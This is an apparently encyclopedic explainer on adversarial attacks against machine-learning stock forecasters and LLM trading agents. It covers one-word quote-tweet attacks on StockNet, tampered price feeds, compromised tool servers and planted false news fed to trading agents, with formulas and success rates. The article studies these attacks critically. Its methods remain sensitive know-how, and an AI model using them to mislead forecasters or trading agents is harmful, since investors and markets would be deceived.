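# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning stock forecasters through manipulated social-media posts

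## How social-media posts become stock forecasts

An adversarial attack on a stock forecaster is an attempt to make a machine-learning model forecast wrongly by tampering with its input data. Many such models use tweets, Reddit posts or news along with prices. Prices come from public records that an outsider cannot easily alter, but anyone with an account can post on social media. An attacker who posts suitable text may therefore change a forecast, and perhaps a trade, without breaking into any computer.

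Computer scientists had studied attacks of this kind on other language software for years. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to try them on stock forecasters, in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*. They changed one word in a copied tweet and counted how often the forecast flipped. Their victim models (the models that the attacker tries to mislead) were three fairly small neural networks. Researchers have since turned to trading agents, which use a large language model to read market data and text and then buy, sell or hold.

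### The forecasting task

The usual task is a yes-or-no question: will this stock close higher on the next trading day than it did on the last? Xu and Cohen (2018), in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices*, set out the version that Xie and colleagues and several others adopted. The label for a stock on day *d* is 1 if its closing price, adjusted for dividends and share splits, is above that of day *d* − 1, and 0 if not. The model sees only posts and prices from a window of earlier days, five in their case. As a formula:

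ŷ(*t*+1) = *f*( *c*(*t*−*h*), …, *c*(*t*); *p*(*t*−*h*), …, *p*(*t*) )

Here *c* is one day's collection of tweets, *p* the price figures, *h* the number of past days the model uses, and ŷ the forecast, up or down.

Twitter users tag a post about a company with a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by the stock's ticker symbol, such as "$GOOG" for Google. Xu and Cohen collected their tweets by searching for these tags. The match doesn't depend on who wrote the post or whether it is true, so a stranger's text can get into the model's input.

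Xu and Cohen's dataset covers 88 stocks from January 2014 to January 2016, made up of eight conglomerates and the ten largest companies in each of eight other industries. They dropped every case in which the price moved by between −0.5% and +0.55%, which removed 38.72% of the total and left 26,614 cases, almost evenly split between rises and falls. The 3,720 test cases come from the last three months of 2015. Dropping small moves makes the task easier than a trader's, because a trader can't know in advance which moves will be small. Xie and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that trading costs would cancel out the profit from small moves anyway.

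Their own experiments used a smaller subset of the same data, with 10,824 cases and 57,533 tweets. That is at most about five tweets per stock per day on average, so one extra post could be a sizeable part of the model's input.

### StockNet, step by step

Xu and Cohen's model, StockNet, starts by sorting tweets into trading days. Because markets close at weekends, posts from Friday, Saturday and Sunday all go towards Monday's forecast, along with Friday's prices. The model uses at most 40 tweets per stock per trading day, and at most 30 words or symbols from each, and discards the rest.

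The model then turns each tweet into a list of numbers. It looks up every word in a table that gives it a vector of 50 numbers (an embedding), in which words with similar uses lie close together. These vectors go through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Trained "gates" control how much of the old summary it keeps at each step. StockNet runs one GRU forwards from the start of the tweet to the ticker symbol and another backwards from the end to the same symbol, then averages their two summaries to represent the tweet. Ending both passes at the symbol helps when a tweet mentions several companies.

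Tweets vary a great deal in quality, so StockNet weights them. A scoring layer rates every tweet of the day, a softmax function turns the ratings into positive weights that add up to one, and the day's text vector is the weighted average

*c* = *u*₁*m*₁ + *u*₂*m*₂ + … + *u*ₖ*m*ₖ

where each *m* is a tweet's vector and each *u* its weight. Since the weights must add up to one, an extra tweet acts in two ways. It brings in its own vector, and it takes weight away from the tweets that were already there.

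The model attaches three price figures to this text vector (the close, high and low, each as a percentage change from the previous close). Another GRU reads the combined vectors in date order. For each day, StockNet also estimates a hidden "driving factor", which Xu and Cohen included to represent the randomness of the market. The model treats this factor as random, with a bell-shaped distribution. It draws samples of the factor during training and uses the distribution's average when forecasting. This design is called a variational autoencoder. The last layer gives one probability that the price will rise and one that it will fall. StockNet makes the same kind of forecast for the earlier trading days in the window and uses a second set of attention weights to feed those into the forecast for the target day.

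The forecast is whichever outcome has the higher probability. A slight change in the probabilities is therefore enough to flip a forecast split 51% to 49%, but not one split 90% to 10%.

The other two victim models in the 2022 study are simpler than StockNet. FinGRU keeps StockNet's encoder for tweets and prices but passes the result to an ordinary GRU layer with attention, without the random factor. FinLSTM does the same with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older gated design with a separate memory cell. For both, Xie and colleagues kept the training checkpoint that did best on the test data, which inflates the models' reported accuracy. Academics built all three models. According to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, trading firms probably did not use them directly, but the researchers thought they were close enough to working systems for the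 same flaws to apply.

### Why 60% was a good score

Xu and Cohen reported these results on their test cases. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect forecasts and about 0 for guessing.

| Predictor | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.89% | −0.002 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model of past prices | 51.39% | −0.021 |
| StockNet, prices only | 54.96% | 0.016 |
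| StockNet, tweets only | 58.23% | 0.072 |
| StockNet, tweets and prices | 58.23% | 0.081 |

These numbers are low for a machine-learning classifier. Prices move mostly on new information, and yesterday's posts contain little of it, so Xu and Cohen could describe 56% accuracy as a generally satisfying result. Tweets alone matched the accuracy of tweets and prices together, so most of the model's advantage over chance came from tweets, which anyone can post.

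*Deep Attentive Learning for Stock Movement Prediction From Social Media Text* (Sawhney, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) added a map of links between companies, such as shared owners, and its model reached about 60% accuracy on the same dataset. In 2022, Xie and colleagues gave "only about 60%" as the state of the art. Traders care about how far accuracy is above 50%. If a model gets 60 forecasts in 100 right and an attacker flips one in ten of only the correct ones, accuracy drops to 54% and the model loses more than half of its edge. Flipping one in six lowers accuracy to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

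Small accuracy gaps between published models are less reliable. With 3,720 test cases, the standard error on an accuracy of 58% is about 0.8 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because stocks tend to move together. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (Albada and Sonola, 2025) retried the task with a newer language model trained on tweets and reported accuracies from 48.3% to 56.9% across settings. The highest was below the 2018 figure, and the setting with the best MCC had the worst accuracy.

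### How well text predicts returns

Stronger language models have not made text much more useful for forecasting stocks. In the one-day forecasts that *TRACE* (2026) compares, past price momentum is right 51.7% of the time, a language model's reading of news sentiment 52.4%, and the best system 55.1%. *A Hybrid Model for Stock Market Forecasting* (2025) reports a gain of about one percentage point from adding news, and a larger gain for companies with heavy press coverage. In *Impact of LLMs news Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction* (2026), sentiment scores from FinBERT, a language model for financial text, raised an LSTM's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 0.541 to 0.564. That gain could be chance, because the standard deviation between runs of the same model was 0.06 to 0.08. With another forecaster, PatchTST, the same scores lowered F1 slightly.

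Older studies of Twitter found more encouraging results. *Event-Aware Sentiment Factors from LLM-Augmented Financial Tweets* (2025) lists several of these studies, including one from 2015 that found gains of 1–2% over the days after a peak in tweet volume. Another, from 2020, found that tweets contain new information but that prices absorb it quickly, leaving traders little time to act.

The best evidence that text helps forecast stock prices comes from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, last revised October 2025), in which GPT-4 scored headlines that appeared after its training data ended. The scores matched the market's first reaction roughly 90% of the time, but nobody could have traded on that reaction. The scores also predicted the slower drift that followed, mainly for small stocks and bad news, but the returns from trading on them shrank as more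 investors adopted language models. Even this drift may be hard to profit from. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), written from a hedge fund's point of view, notes that the strategy stops being profitable once daily trading costs reach 0.2%.

Costs also sharply reduced the returns of a strategy in *Stock Market Prediction Using Node Transformer Architecture Integrated with BERT Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which combines prices with sentiment. The strategy earned 22.8% a year before costs and 14.6% after them, against 13.9% for holding the S&P 500. The paper acknowledges survivor bias in its choice of stocks, which could easily account for the remaining 0.7-point advantage.

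Zhang and Zhang give more reasons to doubt many of the published figures. The StockNet data cover only two years, too short to include a full cycle of rising and falling markets. Some datasets leak the answer because the inputs for predicting a share's jump include posts describing how far it has just jumped. The same news can also mean opposite things at different times. Investors welcome strong job figures when inflation is falling but worry about them when the economy is overheating. Zhang and Zhang also cite an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before betting on the market. The bettors got the direction right 51.5% of the time, and 16% of them went bust.

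A weak signal offers little protection against an attacker, though, because anyone who can manipulate a forecast can influence some of the orders of a fund that trades on it.

### From classifiers to trading agents

StockNet learns directly from past price moves and doesn't output an interpretation of each tweet. Other systems first score the sentiment of each text, then pass the score to a separate forecaster. For a long time, these scores came from counting positive and negative terms from word lists, a method that handles negation, context and sarcasm poorly. Language models handle all three better. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) compares the two approaches on posts about GameStop, AMC and Nokia from the Reddit forum r/WallStreetBets. The word-list scores were of little use for predicting direction. The language-model measures,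 which also covered sarcasm and bullishness, did better in some cases but were too inconsistent to serve as a forecast on their own.

In *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) describe a full pipeline of this type. Their system groups near-identical news articles and keeps one per story, so that a repeated report counts only once. GPT-4o mini then rates how likely the story is to be negative, neutral or positive for the company. A neural network combines the ratings with price and volume data to estimate both the expected return and its uncertainty. An allocation rule turns the estimates into a portfolio of small American stocks. The researchers tested more than a thousand combinations of settings, all on data from 2025, and the best had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns) of 2.33 after trading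 costs of 1%. Because this is the best of many results from a single year, it is probably too high as a guide to other years.

Trading agents, which some retail brokers now support, combine reading, forecasting and decision-making. Zhang and Zhang describe a cycle in which the agent gathers data, reasons about it and acts, often with a search tool for fresh information and a memory of earlier events. Some systems use one agent, while others divide the work among several. In FinArena, three agents study prices, news and company statements, and a fourth weighs their findings against the investor's appetite for risk and makes the decision. In the *TRACE* comparison, an agent called FinMem correctly predicted 54.4% of one-day moves, against 52.9% for XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees. Agents have so far improved accuracy only modestly, but they have greatly changed how text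 is used, because the language model now reads the post itself before an order is placed.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases involve images. IBM Research describes an earlier experiment in which a pattern printed on a T-shirt hid its wearer from software that detects people.

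Xie and colleagues reversed a forecast by adding a copy of a real tweet with one word changed. The original tweet said that the mining company BHP would spin off some assets, with "details expected to be filled in on Tuesday", and StockNet forecast a rise. When they added a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled", StockNet forecast a fall, although the company's news was the same in both versions. The altered sentence is odd English, so a careful reader might well notice it, though the researchers thought people would be unlikely to.

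Finding such a word is harder than finding a change to a picture. A pixel's brightness is a number, and an attacker can raise or lower it by a tiny amount. With access to the model, the attacker can also compute the gradient, which shows in one calculation whether to brighten or darken each pixel to push the output towards the wrong answer. Thousands of changes too small for a viewer to see then add up to a large effect on the output.

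Words can't be changed by tiny amounts. No word lies one per cent of the way from "filled" to "exercised". An attacker can calculate which way to move a word's numerical embedding, but a point between two embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to choose which tweets to copy, which words to change and which synonyms to use. A 20-word tweet with ten synonyms for every word has 200 one-word variants, 19,000 two-word variants and over a million three-word variants. Readers can see every change, and any change may alter the meaning.

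To get round this, Xie and colleagues let each yes-or-no choice take any value between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient as they would with pixels, then convert the fractions back into a definite tweet and word. This conversion can lose some of the effect, because the best blend of several words may not resemble any one of them.

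## What an attacker can and cannot change

In many attacks on text classifiers, the attacker wrote the text and can edit all of it, as when a spammer rewords an email until it gets past the filter. A stock forecaster, however, reads text written mostly by other people. Xie and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of attack. A manipulation attack alters posts already in the model's input, which an ordinary Twitter user can't do to someone else's tweet. A concatenation attack leaves those posts alone and adds new ones. Nearly all of their experiments use concatenation, and they assume the attacker can't change prices.

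### The quote tweet and its limits

On Twitter, a quote tweet shares another user's tweet along with a comment. Xie and colleagues imitate this feature with an adversarial quote tweet, a copy of a real tweet with a word replaced or deleted. The copy keeps the ticker symbol and almost all of the original wording, so the filter that collected the original should collect the copy too. The day's collection then contains both tweets.

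The attacker's choices of tweet, word and replacement can each be written as a 0 or a 1. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the attacker copies tweet *i*, *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the attacker changes word *j* of that tweet, and *r*ᵢⱼₖ be 1 if candidate *k* replaces that word. The limits are then

Σᵢ *x*ᵢ ≤ tweet budget

Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ ≤ word budget, for every tweet *i*

Σₖ *r*ᵢⱼₖ = 1, for every word *j* of every tweet *i*

Each changed word gets exactly one replacement. To delete a word, the attacker replaces it with a blank filler. The attack budget consists of a tweet budget and a word budget, both set to 1 in the main experiments.

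A small tweet budget keeps the attack hard to notice, because moderators could easily spot a burst of near-identical posts. The word budget keeps each copy close to its original. Without it, the attacker could write anything, and a flipped forecast would no longer show that the model is sensitive to small changes.

To preserve meaning, replacement words must also come from a list of the original word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. Xie and colleagues wanted copies that state nothing false and that both human readers and Twitter's moderation system would accept. This restriction preserves meaning only loosely, because words with opposite meanings, such as "rise" and "fall", often appear in similar contexts, so they can be neighbours in GloVe. In the published examples, "Top Buy Stocks" became "Top unsettled Stocks", which removes the recommendation to buy,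 and "at moment" became "at playday", which isn't English. The researchers don't report testing the copies on readers or moderators.

Finally, the simulated attacker can add posts only on the current day and cannot backdate them. When the model runs on day *t* to forecast day *t* + 1, the copies are added to the collection for day *t*. With a five-day window, the other four days of text and all the prices stay the same.

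The simulated attacker has an advantage that a real one would lack, because the method picks the best tweet and word using all the tweets collected that day. A real attacker would have to post before the model collected its data, and tweets that other people posted later would change the effect of the attacker's copy.

### Adding text instead of editing it

Xie and colleagues trace their approach to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which tested software that answers questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. Changing a word in the paragraph could change the correct answer, so Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence and left the original text as it was.

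The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) summarises two ways to build sentences that mislead question-answering models. One method produces a grammatical sentence that resembles the question but doesn't contradict the correct answer. The other adds a string of arbitrary English words. The grammatical sentences lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, from 75% to 36%. The models had trouble telling a sentence that answers the question from one that only appears to. People had to correct errors in the generated sentences, so the attack was not fully automatic. The models date from 2017, so the size of the drop is no guide to current systems.

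Jia and Liang added text to keep the correct answer unchanged, whereas Xie and colleagues did so because a Twitter user can't edit other people's tweets. A person can see that the software's answer is wrong by reading Jia and Liang's paragraph, but can't tell from five tweets that a forecast of a fall is wrong, because the correct answer depends on the next day's price. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked only the cases that the model originally got right, so that any flipped forecast would be an error.

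### Why editing the original works better

To measure how much the ban on editing weakens the attack, Xie and colleagues tested two versions of their method on StockNet, both limited to one tweet and one replaced word. The concatenation version added the altered tweet alongside the original, while the manipulation version replaced the original with it. They write that manipulation "remarkably outperforms" concatenation, and its success rate was comparable to those of the best published attacks on other text models. A study that let its attacker edit existing tweets would therefore greatly overstate what an ordinary user could do to StockNet.

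The researchers don't explain the gap, but the way StockNet averages tweets accounts for part of it. Let *c* again be the weighted average of the day's tweet vectors. Suppose that one tweet has vector *m* and weight *u*, that changing a word moves its vector to *m* + *δ*, and that the tweet's attention rating stays the same. Editing the original moves the day's average by

*uδ*

Adding the altered copy alongside the original moves it by

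[*u* / (1 + *u*)] × [*δ* + (*m* − *c*)]

The changed word has less effect in the second case because the copy shares the total weight with every tweet already there. If the original was the only tweet that day, the effect drops by half, from *δ* to 0.5*δ*. With five equally weighted tweets, it drops only from 0.2*δ* to about 0.17*δ*.

The term *m* − *c* comes from repeating the rest of the tweet, not from the changed word. The repetition pulls the average towards the original message. If that message supported the correct forecast, the copy partly reinforces that forecast, and the effect of the changed word has to outweigh the extra support. An attacker who can edit the original tweet removes some of its support instead.

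This calculation is only a rough guide, because changing a word can also change the tweet's attention rating, and the layers after the average can magnify a small difference. Repetition can help an attacker who picks a tweet that already points towards the wrong forecast. On a day with several tweets, the loss of weight alone looks too small to explain a large gap, so the untouched evidence in the original probably matters more.

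### Attackers who can reach the prices

An attacker with only a social-media account cannot alter the price data that a forecaster receives. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can alter prices on their way to the victim. This attacker might intercept the data between a broker and a trading program, break into the broker's systems, or be the broker. The market price doesn't change, but the victim receives a false copy of it.

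The researchers attacked three models that read 25 minutes of prices and forecast whether the share will be higher or lower five minutes later. Prices would change before an attacker could calculate the best change for a given moment, so the researchers calculated one fixed pattern of small changes in advance for each stock and model. They used 120 samples from three trading days to calculate the pattern, then added it to prices from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or a few cents on a $141 share.

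The attack was meant to make the models forecast a rise every time, and on average they did so for more than 92% of the samples. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because half of the samples were real rises and the models would have forecast many of them without any tampering. In a test on 15 stocks, the study's measure of flipped forecasts was between 40% and 44%, compared with 16% to 18% for random changes of the same size. The attack was still very effective, but it depends on controlling a data feed. A trader could catch the tampering by comparing prices from several brokers, although Nehemya and colleagues note that this costs money and that untampered feeds sometimes differ too.

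An attacker can also change price data by trading, without breaking into anything. In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) simulated an attacker who saw only the anonymous list of buy and sell orders. The attacker trained a simple model to predict the next price move, then placed small orders meant to mislead a market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker's median profit fell to 92% of its normal level. Random orders lowered it to 95%, so designing the orders to mislead added little. The attacker lost money on average, whereas posting a tweet costs almost nothing.

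### Attackers inside the trading system

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker much deeper access. They tested two kinds of trading agent in a backtest, a replay of a trading strategy on historical prices. An "adaptive" agent lets its language model decide which tools to use and when, while a "procedural" agent always follows the same steps of analysis, decision and order. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks through one October, with no trading costs. The researchers tampered with one part of the system at a time. The table shows the total return for the month.

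| What the attacker changed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.81% | 0.91% or 0.99% |
| News and social-media text | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Instructions to the language model | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| Saved records of past trades | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| Holdings reported to the agent | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The last row shows how much harm a false report of the agent's own holdings can do. The procedural agent kept receiving reports that it owned a stock, so it kept selling and ended up with a huge short position (a bet that the price will fall) in a rising market. The adaptive agent received the opposite report, that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying, and it made money because the price went up.

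Only the text row is close to what a social-media user could attempt. The adaptive agent earned 11.59% with genuine news, and false news cut this by more than half. *TradeTrap* describes the procedural agent's 5.83% as close to its result without an attack, but elsewhere the paper gives clean returns below 1%. By those figures, the agent did better with false news than with no attack, which is poor evidence that it can resist misinformation. One month of trading is too short to separate such effects from luck. The researchers also replaced the genuine text about their chosen stocks instead of adding to it, which makes the experiment a manipulation attack that someone with a public account couldn't carry out.

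In another test, Yan and colleagues took over the tool server, the program from which the adaptive agent requests prices and posts. They made it report that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%, then that they had recovered. The agent bought during the false crash and sold everything the next day. A day later it made no trades, because it wrongly counted Apple shares as still among its holdings.

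Most of these attacks require the attacker to have already broken into the operator's computers, and someone with that access might simply steal from the account. The tool server is a more plausible weak point, because some retail brokers support trading agents that can use third-party tools. A dishonest publisher of such a tool could supply false data without breaking in.

### Attackers with only a public account

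*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) assumes the weakest attacker, someone who has a public account on a platform such as X (formerly Twitter) and doesn't know the victim's model, parameters or instructions. The attacker has no money to trade with and can't break into a major news agency, but can post a plausible false claim about a company, written like ordinary news. As in the quote-tweet attack, the post is added to the genuine text without replacing any of it.

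Many real people fit this description, but the study doesn't always keep to it. Its list of possible channels includes fake press-release services and compromised news feeds, which require more than an account. It also describes a stronger attack, which Wang and Saxena present as an upper bound, by someone who knows which model the agent runs and has watched its recent trades.

Xie and colleagues assume an attacker with a similar ability to post but far more knowledge. Their attack is white-box, meaning the attacker can see the victim model's parameters and gradients. Trading firms keep their models secret, so a white-box attacker would need an insider, a leak or a victim that uses a public model unchanged. According to IBM Research, the company released the attack tool as open-source software, which reduces the skill required but doesn't reveal anyone's parameters. Without gradients, the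 attacker could still change words at random, but this worked less well than the calculated replacements on all three victim models. Xie and colleagues leave black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the parameters or gradients, to future work.

Some attackers fall between these two cases because they can test texts on the victim and see how it responds. Wang and Saxena cite AutoRedTrader, a system that uses the victim agent's reactions to improve its false stories. This kind of access is realistic if the victim is a product anyone can sign up for, but much less so if it is a private fund.

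### Would the model collect the post?

These posts can work only if the victim's system collects them. A copied tweet would have matched the ticker search that produced the StockNet data. Xie and colleagues argue that their copies would probably pass other filters too, because they are based on tweets that had already passed, but they didn't test this. They added the copies to a stored dataset, and Wang and Saxena placed their claims directly in a simulated agent's news. Neither team posted anything on a live platform, which would have risked misleading real investors.

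A working system could be more selective than a ticker search. It might ignore accounts that are new or have few followers, or accept only a few top items per stock each day. A filter for near-identical tweets, like the one Kargarzadeh and colleagues apply to news articles, would probably treat a one-word variant as a duplicate. If the filter then kept the copy and dropped the original, the attack would have the same effect as editing the original tweet, which is stronger than the effect of adding a copy.

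Wang and Saxena mention work by Rizvani and colleagues, who surveyed web-scraping software, platforms and practitioners to argue that altered headlines could reach trading systems. Their survey concerns headlines with hidden changes, so it doesn't settle whether a feed would accept an ordinary tweet from an unknown account.

The published success rates measure only how often a post flips the forecast once the system has collected it. An attacker's overall success rate also depends on how many of their posts the system collects. If it collected one in four, a 60% success rate among collected posts would mean 15% among all posts.

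The poisoned share, the fraction of posts a system reads that come from the attacker, also depends on how many other posts there are. On a day with five genuine tweets about a stock, one tweet from the attacker makes up a sixth of what StockNet reads. On a day when the model reaches its limit of 40 tweets, the share is 2.5%, or zero if the model discards the attacker's tweet. For a model that averages its posts, companies that few people discuss should be easier targets than Apple or Google.

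### Would an attack on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't see the victim model could build a substitute, find a post that fools it and hope that the post also fools the victim. Computer scientists call this transfer. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether a tweet made for one of their models would fool another. Their statement that the attack "is not transferable" refers to the gap between manipulation and concatenation on StockNet. A transfer test between their three models would have been an easy one, because all three use the same design for reading tweets.

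Nehemya and colleagues used IBM and Apple shares to test whether price changes calculated for one model would also work against two others. The changes made those two forecast a rise in 93% to 95% of samples, about as often as the model they were calculated for. The researchers attributed this to the models' shared code for preparing the data. All three had also been trained on the same prices. A rival firm's model would probably differ more, although models built on the same open-source program could share its weaknesses.

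An attacker doesn't need a substitute model to fabricate posts. Wang and Saxena tried twelve false claims on four language models from three companies, testing each claim three times on each of three stocks, for 108 trials per model. The claims changed between 46% and 72% of decisions, depending on the model. The researchers chose the twelve claims that worked best on their main test agent, which used one of the four models, so a typical false claim would do worse. They also placed each claim at the top of the news, a position a real attacker couldn't choose.

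False claims plausibly carry over between models more easily than one-word changes do. A swap such as "exercised" for "filled" exploits the numbers that one network learned, and another network may have learned different ones. Any model that can process English interprets a report of an executive's arrest in much the same way. But a false claim has to concern the right company. When Wang and Saxena showed an agent a claim about one company while it was deciding on another's stock, the decision changed only 7% of the time, so an attacker would need a separate post for nearly every stock.

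## Computing a one-word change to a tweet, and how often it worked

Xie and colleagues use the victim model's gradients to choose which tweet to copy, which word to change and what to replace it with. They adapted the calculation from *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which attacked neural networks that summarise computer programs. That attack renamed variables or inserted print statements, and calculated both where to make a change and which name to use. It succeeded about one and a half times as often as the best earlier attack, which picked the places at random.

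Srikant and colleagues could rename variables freely because renaming them doesn't change what a program does. But replacing a word in a tweet can change its meaning, so Xie and colleagues had to restrict the replacement words. They also needed an extra step to choose which tweet to change, since a day's input usually contains several.

### The three choices as a formula

The limits in the previous section used *x*, *y* and *r* for the attacker's choices of tweet, word and replacement. Xie and colleagues call them *m*, *z* and *u*, with 1 again meaning yes and 0 no. (This *m* is a list of choices, not the tweet vector of the earlier averages.) The altered text for day *t* is then

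*c*′ₜ = (1 − *m*·*z*) · *c*ₜ + *m*·*z*·*u* · *S*(*c*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the day's genuine tweets, *S*(*c*ₜ) is the set of candidate replacements for each word in them, and the dots mean entry-by-entry multiplication. For words the attacker leaves alone, *m*·*z* is 0 and the formula returns the original. For the target word, *m*·*z* is 1, so the first term is zero and the second gives the replacement.

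Suppose the BHP tweet was the first of three tweets about the company that day. (The paper doesn't give the real number.) Then *m* is (1, 0, 0). The word "filled" is the thirteenth of the tweet's sixteen words, so the thirteenth entry of *z* for that tweet is 1 and the other fifteen are 0. In the list of candidates to replace "filled", *u* is 1 for "exercised" and 0 for everything else. The model then reads the three genuine tweets and the altered copy.

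To find the best choices, the attacker solves

minimise *L*( *c*′ₜ ∪ *c*ₜ₋ₕ, …, *c*ₜ ; *p*ₜ₋ₕ, …, *p*ₜ ; *f* ) over *m*, *z* and *u*

subject to the same limits as before on tweets, words and replacements.

As before, *f* is the victim model, *h* is the number of past days it uses, and *p* is the price figures. The union ∪ adds the altered copies to the genuine tweets. The attack loss *L* falls as the model moves towards the wrong forecast.

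Xie and colleagues use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an outcome. They don't say which outcome, but with only two possible forecasts, they presumably mean the incorrect one. If StockNet gives a fall a 45% chance when the correct answer is a rise, the loss is 0.80. If an altered tweet raises that chance to 55%, the loss drops to 0.60 and the forecast flips to a fall. An attacker can use the loss to tell, well before the forecast flips, whether a change is helping.

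The attacker can do this calculation without knowing tomorrow's price. Xie and colleagues attack only forecasts that turned out to be correct, so pushing the model away from the correct answer is the same as pushing it away from its original forecast, which anyone with a copy of the model can see.

### Where the replacement words come from

The candidates for each word are its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings based on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. "Exercised" may have become a candidate for "filled" because brokers fill orders and investors exercise options. In the BHP tweet, though, the company was going to fill in details, so "exercised" doesn't make sense there.

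This is a known weakness of plain GloVe embeddings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) reports that they scored 0.41 on SimLex-999, a test of how well embeddings match human judgements of similar meaning, where 1 is perfect. Adjusting the vectors to push apart pairs of opposites from WordNet, a dictionary database, raised the score to 0.52.

Xie and colleagues credit their synonym sets to *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced a widely used word-swapping attack, TextFooler. But TextFooler's method for choosing synonyms is stricter than the one they describe. It uses embeddings made specially for finding synonyms, rejects any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word, and checks that the whole sentence still has a similar meaning after the swap. The part-of-speech rule alone would probably have stopped "unsettled" from replacing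 "Buy".

### Blending words and tweets

During the search, the attacker's choices take fractional values so that the solver can use gradients. Xie and colleagues handle the choice of replacement word differently from the choices of tweet and target word.

Each candidate replacement has a score, which a softmax function converts into a weight. The model's input is the weighted average of the candidates' embeddings. Suppose "filled" has three candidates, each with a score of 0 and so a weight of one third. If the gradient raises the score of one candidate, "exercised", to 2, its weight becomes 0.79 and the other two drop to 0.11 each. When the search ends, the candidate with the greatest weight replaces the original word.

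Blending doesn't work for choosing the target word. Mixing all the words of a tweet in proportion to their weights would leave a single imaginary word where the tweet used to be, and mixing the tweets would leave a single imaginary tweet. So Xie and colleagues keep every word in its place and replace each one partially. The vector at each position becomes

(1 − *m*ᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ) × original word + *m*ᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ × blend of candidates

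With *m*ᵢ at 0.6 and *z*ᵢⱼ at 0.5, for instance, the word is 70% original and 30% replacement.

A search over blends can do at least as well as a search over real words, because each real word is itself a blend with all the weight on one candidate. Liu, Li and colleagues prove this for a similar attack on financial language models in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (2026). The effect can still weaken when the attacker turns the blend back into words, so their method gradually forces each blend towards a single word as the attack starts to work. Xie and colleagues use a milder constraint, a penalty in the loss that favours choices close to 0 or 1, and report similar results without it.

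### Two ways to search

The joint optimisation (JO) solver adjusts all three sets of choices at once. In each round it computes the gradient, moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the attack loss, and then resets *m* and *z* to the nearest values that fit the budgets. This method is called projected gradient descent. Suppose the tweet budget is 1 and a step leaves *m* at (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), which adds up to 1.3. The solver subtracts 0.1 from each value to get (0.6, 0.4, 0), which adds up to 1. When the search ends, the solver copies the tweet with the highest value, in this case the first.

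During the search, JO adds a copy of every tweet collected that day, because otherwise there would be no gradient for the tweets it had left out. If a stock has three tweets, the model therefore receives six during the search but only four in the actual attack, so a word that works well in the search may not work in the attack.

The alternating greedy optimisation (AGO) solver, which produced the BHP example, makes the choices one at a time. It would first add a trial copy of each BHP tweet and keep the one that most increases the model's error. It would then look for the word in that tweet whose alteration increases the error most, and arrive at "filled". Next, it would use the softmax blend to choose a replacement from the candidates, ending with "exercised", and start another round with the new word in place. The solver is "greedy" because it takes whatever looks best at each step, so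 it can miss a combination in which neither the tweet nor the word stands out on its own.

AGO's trial copies match the real attack more closely than JO's, but the solver has to run the model many times when there are many tweets or a large budget. Xie and colleagues ran both searches for up to ten rounds, and the loss stopped improving after about four. The share of flipped forecasts rose over the same four rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly, probably because lowering the loss for a blend doesn't always help once the blend is replaced with a real word. They also tried averaging the loss over ten slightly randomised versions of the choices, which had helped Srikant and colleagues, but it made no difference.

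### How often the forecast flipped

Xie and colleagues trained their models on 9,416 cases and tested them on 1,408, taken from seven separate periods between 2014 and 2016. Because they attacked only correct forecasts, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = correct forecasts that became wrong ÷ all forecasts that were correct before the attack

The table gives the ASR for each model with one copied tweet and one changed word. In the random attack, chance replaces the solver.

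| Victim model | Random replacement | JO replacement | AGO replacement | Random deletion | JO deletion | AGO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 12.1% | 11.0% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% | 4.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

Replacing one word chosen by JO flipped about one correct forecast in six. On StockNet, that was nearly four times the random attack's rate. If the model was right in about 60% of the 1,408 cases, it had roughly 845 correct forecasts, of which JO flipped about 142 and the random attack about 38. The standard errors of the two flip rates would be 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

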